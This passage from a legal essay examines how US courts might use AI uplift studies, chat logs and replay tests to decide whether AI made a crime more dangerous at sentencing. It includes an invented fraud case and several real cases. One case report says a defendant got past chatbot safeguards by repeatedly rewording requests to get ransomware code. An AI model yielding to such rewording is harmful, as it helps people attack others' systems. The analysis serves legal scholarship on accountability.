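| Acceptance in the field | High for randomized trials, lower for an estimate calculated after the trial | Not required |
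| Application to the defendant | The expert needs a reliable way to get from the group to this man | The judge can weigh the trial alongside the chat log |

A court might treat the main outcome and the combined estimate differently. The defense could object that the main outcome rests on too few successes, and that the researchers chose the statistical model for the combined estimate after the study. A judge could reasonably admit both results and let the two sides argue over their weaknesses.

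Applying the results to the defendant would be harder. The prosecutor's expert, like an expert on eyewitness research, would probably have to describe only the general findings and leave the jury to apply them.

Jurors would also have more chance to hear the research questioned. Under *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), which Furman summarizes, an expert may not tell jurors what an absent analyst reported if the analyst made the report for use in a prosecution. The rule would probably cover a test that the prosecutor ordered for the trial, so whoever ran the test would have to testify. It would probably not cover the Active Site paper, because the researchers did not do their work for a criminal case. The rule comes from the right to confront witnesses, which appeals courts generally hold does not apply at sentencing.

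Even if the court admitted the study, the prosecutor would still have to prove the case. The table below uses the combined estimate and assumes that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that the defendant resembles the study's participants, and that the study is the only evidence.

| If AI must have raised the chance of success by at least | Chance that it did | More likely than not? | Beyond a reasonable doubt? |
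|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 86% | Yes | No |
| A quarter | 65% | Yes | No |
| A half | 43% | No | No |
| Double | 14% | No | No |

At sentencing, the prosecutor would win under the two lowest thresholds and lose under the others, so the outcome would depend on what "significantly" means. Before a jury, the study would not be enough under any threshold. The prosecutor would need other evidence, such as a chat log showing that the man was stuck until the chatbot solved the problem.

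### Would proposed Rule 707 apply?

The federal courts have been working on a rule for AI evidence, proposed Rule 707, but it addresses a different problem. It would apply when someone presents an AI system's output, such as a face-recognition match, without an expert who can explain the system. That output would have to meet the same four requirements as expert testimony.

The committee responsible for the rule voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May 2026 the committee held it back because members first wanted to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organize a symposium, according to Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026). *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from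 LCJ, a group of companies and corporate defense lawyers, gives October 2026 as the date of the symposium, which was to consider whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

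If the rule took effect, it would not cover most uplift evidence. The revised draft applies only to court trials, so it would not affect sentencing. An uplift trial is also research that people conduct on AI, and an expert can explain and defend it. The rule might apply if a prosecutor asked a chatbot to estimate from the defendant's chat log how much help he had received, then showed jurors the answer without calling an expert. If an expert relied on the chatbot's estimate, Rule 702 would already apply.

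### The imagined ordinary case

If Congress put "significantly more dangerous" into a statute, a defendant could argue that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague. His best precedent is the Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, a crime that then usually carried at most ten years. A federal law raised the sentence to between 15 years and life for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun as one of the three.

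Judges applying that clause had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky it was, without considering how Johnson had actually kept the shotgun. Judges could picture very different ordinary cases. In an earlier case about attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a homeowner chasing the burglar and a violent struggle, while the dissent had imagined the burglar running away when someone shouted from a window. Judges also did not know how much risk was enough for the clause to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the two uncertainties together made the clause too vague, and it struck down a similar clause for the same reasons in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018).

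The Court doubted that research could save the clause. It had once relied on a Sentencing Commission report to decide that people who fail to report to prison are not "significantly more likely than others to attack" whoever comes to arrest them. But no comparable reports existed for tens of thousands of other crimes, and the studies that did exist might have flawed methods, focus on rare forms of a crime, or contradict one another.

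The justices did not object to laws that require a judge or jury to decide whether a defendant's real conduct created a "substantial risk". Monaco's phrase is closer to those laws, because it concerns a crime that the defendant actually committed. How close depends on what the crime is compared with. If it is compared with a typical fraud, the court again has to imagine the ordinary case. If it is compared with the same fraud without AI, the court starts from a real case but still has to imagine what the defendant would have done instead. Courts deal with that kind of question when they decide whether a victim would have lived if they had not taken a drug, as in *Burrage*.

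The word "significantly" has the other weakness the Court found in *Johnson*, because it leaves unclear how much added danger is enough. But the Court accepted that each uncertainty might be tolerable by itself. A statute that compared the crime with the same crime committed without AI would therefore probably survive a challenge, while one that compared it with the typical crime would be at more risk.

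Uplift data could make the estimates of danger less arbitrary, but only for some crimes. Researchers have concentrated on biology, phishing and hacking, whereas Monaco's warnings also covered price fixing and market manipulation. Congress could set the missing threshold, which data cannot supply, by requiring, for example, that AI at least doubled the chance of success compared with web search. Such a law would be much clearer, but on the present evidence, prosecutors could rarely prove to a jury that a case met the threshold.

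### Why a vague guideline would survive

The Sentencing Commission could use Monaco's phrase without facing a vagueness challenge. The Guidelines once contained the same clause that the Court struck down in *Johnson*, and Travis Beckles received 30 years under it. *Beckles v. United States* (2017) held that defendants cannot challenge the advisory Guidelines as vague, although the Justice Department had agreed with Beckles that they should be able to. Judges once chose any sentence they liked within the limits set by Congress, and the Court had never found that system unconstitutionally vague. It reasoned that adding advice on how to choose could hardly make it so.

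Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought this was a serious mistake. Judges start from the guideline range, and she noted that more than 80 percent of sentences at the time fell within it, or below it at the government's request. One judge might interpret a vague guideline by studying statistics and another by gut instinct. A defendant could ask for less, but would be "negotiating from a baseline he cannot control or predict". Fewer sentences now fall within the range, which weakens her argument a little, but the range still influences many sentences outside it.

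A defendant sentenced under a vague AI guideline would have to challenge the evidence instead. He could argue that the uplift study was too unreliable for section 6A1.3, or that it did not support the prosecutor's claim. The U.S. Supreme Court also left due process protections against false evidence in place, citing a 1948 case in which a judge had relied on "extensively and materially false" information about a defendant who had no lawyer. A defendant needs to see the evidence to make any of these arguments well.

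### Evidence that developers hold

AI developers have much of the best evidence about their own models. They may have the full results of trials they published only in part or not at all, and working copies of models that the public can no longer use. They also have a stake in what a court decides. If it found that a model had made an attack significantly more dangerous, the victims might use the same evidence to sue the company. But a developer that wants credit for being cautious may overstate the danger.

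Prosecutors can get this material more easily than defendants can. They can use grand jury subpoenas and search warrants during the investigation, and a developer may prefer to cooperate with the government. A defendant can ask the judge to order a company to hand over documents, but he usually has to identify them and show that they are relevant, which is difficult when he does not know which studies exist. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must disclose evidence that could reduce the sentence, but only if they or the investigators working with them have it. If only the developer has an unpublished trial that found no uplift, the defendant might never see it.

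The defendant's expert could try to test the model directly. The draft note to Rule 707 that Furman reproduces is a possible guide to how much access would be fair. Under it, judges would consider whether independent evaluators had examined the system, and whether they and the opposing side could use it, for instance through "meaningfully available research licenses". An ordinary chatbot account would be a poor substitute, because the expert might lose it after asking for help attacking a network, and the version the defendant used might no longer be available.

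Some studies stay secret because they could help someone build a weapon, and a prosecutor might compare such a study to a confidential informant. The commentary to section 6A1.3 lets a judge consider an unidentified informant's statements if there is good reason to hide the person's identity and enough other evidence supports the statements. Preventing an epidemic is a good reason for secrecy, and published trials might support the secret study's findings. But when police protect an informant, the defendant usually still learns what the informant said. With a secret study, the defense might not learn what the participants did, what resources the control group could use, or how many people succeeded. Without those details, an expert could not judge whether the result was meaningful.

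### Three ways to get it, and their drawbacks

A judge can issue a protective order that lets the defense lawyer and an expert read the material but forbids them to share it. Judges commonly do this for trade secrets. For hazardous biology, the judge might also bar the defendant from seeing the details, although he may be the only person who can say how the participants' work differed from his. The order would also keep the evidence from other defendants who had used the same model, so each would have to seek access separately. A protective order also gives access only to evidence that already exists.

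The judge could instead appoint a neutral expert, at no cost to the defendant. This would help most when only the prosecution could afford an expert. But few people have run uplift trials, and many of them work for developers, are funded by them or depend on them for access to models. Judges also tend to trust experts they appoint. If the appointed expert made a mistake, such as treating an odds ratio as a risk ratio, a defendant without his own expert might not discover it.

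Many federal defendants have appointed lawyers, who need the court's permission to spend much on experts. One public defender's office could pay for a careful review of the uplift trials on a widely used chatbot and send it to other offices. Each lawyer would then need an expert only for questions about the individual client, but the review would need regular updates because new models appear so often.

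Government AI institutes are a third possible source of evidence. Britain's AISI commissioned the RAND hacking trial and tests unreleased models. An institute could keep old versions of models for later testing, or check a developer's secret results for the court. But institutes mainly study the most serious threats, so they may have little to offer in an ordinary fraud case. They often depend on developers for access and may have promised to keep what they learn confidential. A defendant might also doubt an American institute's independence, because it would belong to the government prosecuting him. An American court generally cannot compel a British institute to produce anything.

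If none of these sources gives the defense a fair chance to examine a study, the judge can refuse to rely on it. Section 6A1.3 supports this by requiring that both sides have an adequate opportunity to present information about any important fact in dispute. The secrecy would then hurt the case of the prosecutor, who has to prove the enhancement. Some people whom AI did make more dangerous would get shorter sentences as a result, most likely in weapons cases, where researchers have the strongest reasons to keep their results secret.

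## What the record of a single case can show

Uplift studies describe groups, and developers may keep the most relevant ones private. A court can also examine the defendant's own records, which may show what he asked an AI system to do, how he used the answers, and what he could already do without it. In three recent cases involving AI, the judges did not rely on either kind of evidence in their reported reasons.

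### Three sentencings

Michael Smith of North Carolina made about $8 million in streaming royalties between 2017 and 2024 by using automated accounts to play his own songs. *AI로 음악 만들고 재생은 봇으로...100억대 스트리밍 사기 美 남성 징역형* (정, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 of these accounts at once. From 2018 he worked with an AI music company and obtained hundreds of thousands of songs. The indictment, as reported by Fortune (2024), said he used AI songs so that the fake plays would not alert the platforms, and put the total at about 661,000 plays a day. That would be about 6,600 daily plays per song across 100 songs, but fewer than seven across 100,000.

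Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carried at most five years in his case, according to Music Business Worldwide. Prosecutors asked for nearly four. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors stressed how long the fraud had lasted and that Smith had lied when streaming services questioned him. His lawyers wanted no prison time, arguing that he had barely affected other artists and that the publicity would deter others. On October 6, 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months. He called the fraud "extremely serious" and mentioned its length and the millions stolen, but none of his reported reasons concerned AI.

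The prosecutors gave AI a much larger role in their announcement. In the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), US Attorney Jamie McDonald said that Smith "exploited super intelligence technology to generate a fraud", using the office's new term for AI. But the streams came from automated accounts, and the AI songs mainly helped to hide that. To measure how much they helped, a court could have compared Smith's monthly royalties before and after he started using AI songs, allowing for any accounts he added in the meantime. The platforms' records of which songs they flagged would also have been useful, and an uplift trial would have added little to this evidence.

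In Japan, Ryuki Hayashi used AI to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. La Nación (2024) reports that he was 25 and had no programming experience, and that the police did not think anyone had used the program. According to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*, he got past the chatbots' safeguards by repeatedly rewording his requests, and he said the code took him under six hours. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that the Tokyo District Court sentenced him in October 2024 to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for four years.

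*日本首例!日媒:25岁男子利用AI制造计算机病毒,被判刑* (潘, 2024) reports that Hayashi said he could not have made the program without generative AI. His statement is direct evidence that AI made the difference, and his lack of experience makes it plausible. But a defendant may want to seem less skilled than he is, and people often misjudge how much a chatbot helped them. To judge how dangerous the program was, a court would also need to know whether it worked.

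The Japanese judge's reported reasons were about Hayashi himself. He had acted selfishly and for money, which counted against him, but he had admitted the facts and shown remorse, so the judge suspended the sentence.

The case of Shota Suito, a former elementary school teacher, raised a different question, whether possessing AI-generated naked images of girls was a crime at all. In June 2026 a court in Nagoya sentenced him to three and a half years for possessing such images, among other acts. Jiji Press' *Japan Court Recognizes AI-Created Naked Girl Images as Child Porn* describes this as the first time a Japanese court had applied the country's child pornography law to possessing them. An uplift study could not have helped the court decide whether the law covered the images.

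None of the accounts of these three cases mentions an uplift study or reports that a judge lengthened a sentence because AI had made the crime more dangerous. Press coverage leaves out much of what happens at a sentencing, so AI may have mattered more than it appears.

### Reading a chat log

A court that wanted to know what AI contributed would start with the chat log. The developer's copy is better evidence than the defendant's screenshots, which he could have edited or selected, and prosecutors can get it with a warrant. It may still be incomplete, because the defendant may have deleted some chats, used other services, or run a downloaded model on his own computer. Investigators also need any files he uploaded and any saved instructions that shaped the answers. If other people knew his password, investigators need evidence that he typed the requests himself.

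They then need to find out what he could do before he used AI. His old programs, school records and earlier crimes can help. An earlier attempt without AI is especially useful because it allows a comparison of the same person on nearly the same task, which isn't possible in most uplift trials. But someone who fails without AI on Monday and succeeds with it on Friday might have succeeded on Friday anyway, because people learn from failure. The evidence is stronger if he had failed for months, or if the log shows he was stuck on one error until the chatbot fixed it.

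Most of a long chat log may have contributed nothing to the crime. Investigators can compare the chatbot's answers with the defendant's programs, documents and sent messages to see which answers he used. This is easy for copied text and harder for borrowed ideas. An alarming answer that he did not use may be evidence of what he intended, but it did not make the crime more dangerous unless he learned something from it.

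The answers the defendant did use may have been wrong. If he corrected them, the corrections are evidence of his own skill. If he didn't, the chatbot may have made the crime less likely to succeed. A prosecutor who reads out a detailed answer about breaking into a network should therefore have someone check whether the method works.

An examiner should check whether a web search would have given the defendant the same help, using only pages that existed at the time and search terms that someone with the defendant's knowledge would have chosen. The choice of terms matters because the chatbot's answer supplies technical words that make the right page easy to find. General facts are often easy to find online, but no web page explains why one person's unfinished program keeps crashing. A log full of pasted error messages is therefore usually better evidence that AI mattered than a log full of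 factual questions.

### The replay test

If these records leave the answer unclear, examiners could try a replay test. They would enter the defendant's logged requests into the same version of the model, and have people about as skilled as the defendant attempt a harmless version of the task without the model.

The hypothetical novice who stole a company's bank password is a good candidate. He had never written a program, so the examiners would recruit people who hadn't either and ask them to capture a password on a practice network. They would have as many days as he had and could search the web, but not use AI. The examiners would also send his requests to the chatbot again and test the programs it wrote.

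If the log is complete, the court already has the answers the novice received, so repeating his requests shows only how reliable the help was. If the chatbot produces a working program in 19 of 20 attempts, he could count on it, but if it does so only once, he was lucky. That reliability matters if the court is asking how dangerous his plan was at the outset. Only the recruits can help to estimate what he would have done without the chatbot.

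A small number of recruits gives a rough estimate. If ten people try and all fail, the novice probably needed help, though a group of ten would all fail about 6 percent of the time even if a quarter of such people could succeed. If three of the ten succeed, the court would also have to decide whether the novice was more like those three or the other seven.

The test has several other weaknesses:

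- **Retired models.** The developer may have withdrawn the version the defendant used. Hayashi wrote his program in March 2023, and the court sentenced him 19 months later. Prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT, according to Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), so examiners might not have been able to identify the model at all. Downloadable models are easier to preserve, but the only log may be on the defendant's computer.
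- **Random outputs.** A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. If its first answer changes, the defendant's second message may no longer make sense. Examiners can supply the original conversation up to each request and regenerate only the next answer, but they then learn little about where a different first answer would have led.
- **Missing logs.** A chatbot may have drawn on an earlier conversation that the defendant deleted. Without it, the replay could produce worse help than he received.
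- **Hindsight.** Examiners know which method worked. They might describe the task in a way that gives it away, or search for a page they already know exists. Someone who has not seen the log should write the recruits' instructions.

Some crimes are too dangerous to re-create in a test. Examiners could not ask recruits to make a real virus, for example, and a harmless substitute might be easier or harder than the task the defendant attempted.

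### A fraud case from log to finding

The investment fraudster in the first example took $400,000 from twelve people and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The prosecutor asks for a sentence above the guideline range, arguing that the fraudster's chatbot made the fraud more dangerous. The judge asks whether AI at least doubled the expected harm, compared with the same fraud without AI. The facts and figures are invented, except those from published studies.

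From January to March, the defendant sent a message he had written himself. In April he began using a chatbot, which wrote a new message and drafted his answers to people who replied. The prosecutor points out that he received $60,000 in the three months before April and $340,000 in the three months after, nearly six times as much.

That comparison depends on when the victims paid. One of them, a retired dentist, answered the old message in March and paid $180,000 in May, after several phone calls. The log contains one request about him. The day after the dentist texted that he would invest, the defendant asked for an email with the bank details to be shortened. The investigators therefore sort the victims by the message they answered.

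| | Defendant's own message | Chatbot's message |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| People who replied | 22 (1.1%) | 72 (1.2%) |
| People who paid | 3 (0.15%) | 9 (0.15%) |
| Total loss | $240,000 | $160,000 |

AI contributed almost nothing to the first $240,000. Even if the other $160,000 depended entirely on it, AI multiplied the actual loss by only 1.67. If the legal question were whether AI had doubled the actual loss, the judge could answer no without hearing from an expert.

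But the judge is asking about expected harm, and finding such a rich victim was partly luck. Leaving out the dentist, the old message brought in $60,000 and the new one $160,000. AI could then have raised the loss from $60,000 to $220,000, which is well over double. The judge therefore needs to look at what produced the increase.

The defendant sent three times as many messages after March because he had bought a longer list of addresses. The receipt is dated April 2, a week before his first chat, and he used the same mail-merge program for both messages. AI probably did not cause the increase in volume.

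The new message also seems to have been no more persuasive. The same share of recipients paid, but with only twelve victims, the data are compatible with the chatbot's message being from a quarter as effective as the old one to nearly six times as effective. The comparison of reply rates is more precise, with a risk ratio of about 1.1 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8, so a doubling of the reply rate is unlikely. Among the people who replied, about 14 percent paid after answering the old message and 12.5 percent after answering the new one, so the chatbot's drafts didn't seem to persuade more of them either.

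But the defendant did not choose at random who received which message. If the people on the new list were warier, the chatbot's message may have been better than these figures suggest. An uplift study can provide a comparison that does not depend on his address lists.

The prosecutor's expert testifies that AI makes phishing 2.4 times as effective, citing the experiment on 7,700 people. That figure is for tailored emails, but the log shows that the defendant's chatbot wrote one message for everybody and never looked anyone up. In the same experiment, generic AI emails got no more clicks than generic human ones. This result corrects the expert's claim and gives the judge another reason to think the two messages worked about equally well. The support is modest because clicking a link is much easier than investing money, and the study's human writers may have been better than the defendant.

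The prosecutor's best evidence is a brochure the chatbot wrote for the defendant. In February he had downloaded two real investment brochures and tried to write his own, but gave up after half a page. In April the chatbot wrote ten pages, and he used eight. Three victims, who lost $70,000 between them, say the brochure convinced them. The chatbot also invented a registration number, which turned out to belong to another company. A recipient looked it up in June and called the police, so the brochure also helped end the fraud.

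A replay test might help decide whether the defendant could have produced the brochure himself, which the phishing study can't do. Examiners could give ten people who write about as well as he does the two real brochures and a weekend, then ask readers whether the results were as convincing as the defendant's. If eight people succeeded, the chatbot had probably only saved him time. If none did, his failed attempt in February would look more typical of people like him.

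The judge doesn't need to order that test because, with no sign that the chatbot's messages worked better, even the best result for the prosecutor would not prove a doubling. If the victims would have kept the whole $70,000 without the chatbot, the loss without counting the dentist would have been $150,000 instead of $220,000, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.5. The judge finds that AI probably helped, but that the prosecutor has not shown that it doubled the danger.

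The loss calculation under the Guidelines already includes the brochure's possible contribution. Without the $70,000, the total loss would have been $330,000, below the $350,000 threshold in the loss table, and the defendant's offense level would have been two levels lower. His range remains 27 to 33 months, unless the judge finds sophisticated means for some other reason.

The study could have helped the prosecutor if the log had shown that the chatbot researched every recipient, and if 160 of the 6,000 had replied. That reply rate would have been 2.4 times that of the old message. The experiment found a similar improvement from tailoring, which would make it less convincing for the defense to argue that the new address list was just better.

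### Can courts afford this?

Judges could reasonably object that this turns each sentencing into a research project. They sentence more than 60,000 people a year under the Guidelines, so if AI played a part in one case in 20, running a replay test for each of those cases would mean about 3,000 tests a year.

Most of the work in the fraud case did not require research, however, because prosecutors already collect payment records, emails and victims' statements to prove the loss. An investigator could take an afternoon to sort twelve victims by the message they answered, and the judge could rule out a doubling of the actual loss from that alone. Courts can keep costs down by using the cheapest records first and asking, before anyone pays for a test, whether any plausible result would change the sentence.

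The prosecutor also chooses whether to raise the issue. In Smith's case, prosecutors could ask for nearly four years based on the money, the length of the fraud and the lies, without proving how much difference the AI songs had made. If proving AI's effect would be expensive and add only a few months to the sentence, prosecutors can leave it out.

The objection is stronger when the prosecutor does raise the issue. An appointed lawyer may have to answer a replay test within weeks, without money to run another. A judge can allow more time and pay for an expert, but doing so often would delay other cases. Refusing the increase would usually be better than deciding it on a test that only one side could afford.

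Relying on chat logs could also mean a longer sentence for an offender who kept his chat history than for one who got the same AI help with the same crime but kept no record. Deleting chats after an investigation begins can itself raise a sentence, as obstruction of justice. But an offender who routinely deletes them, or runs a private model that saves nothing, may leave no evidence of how much AI helped.
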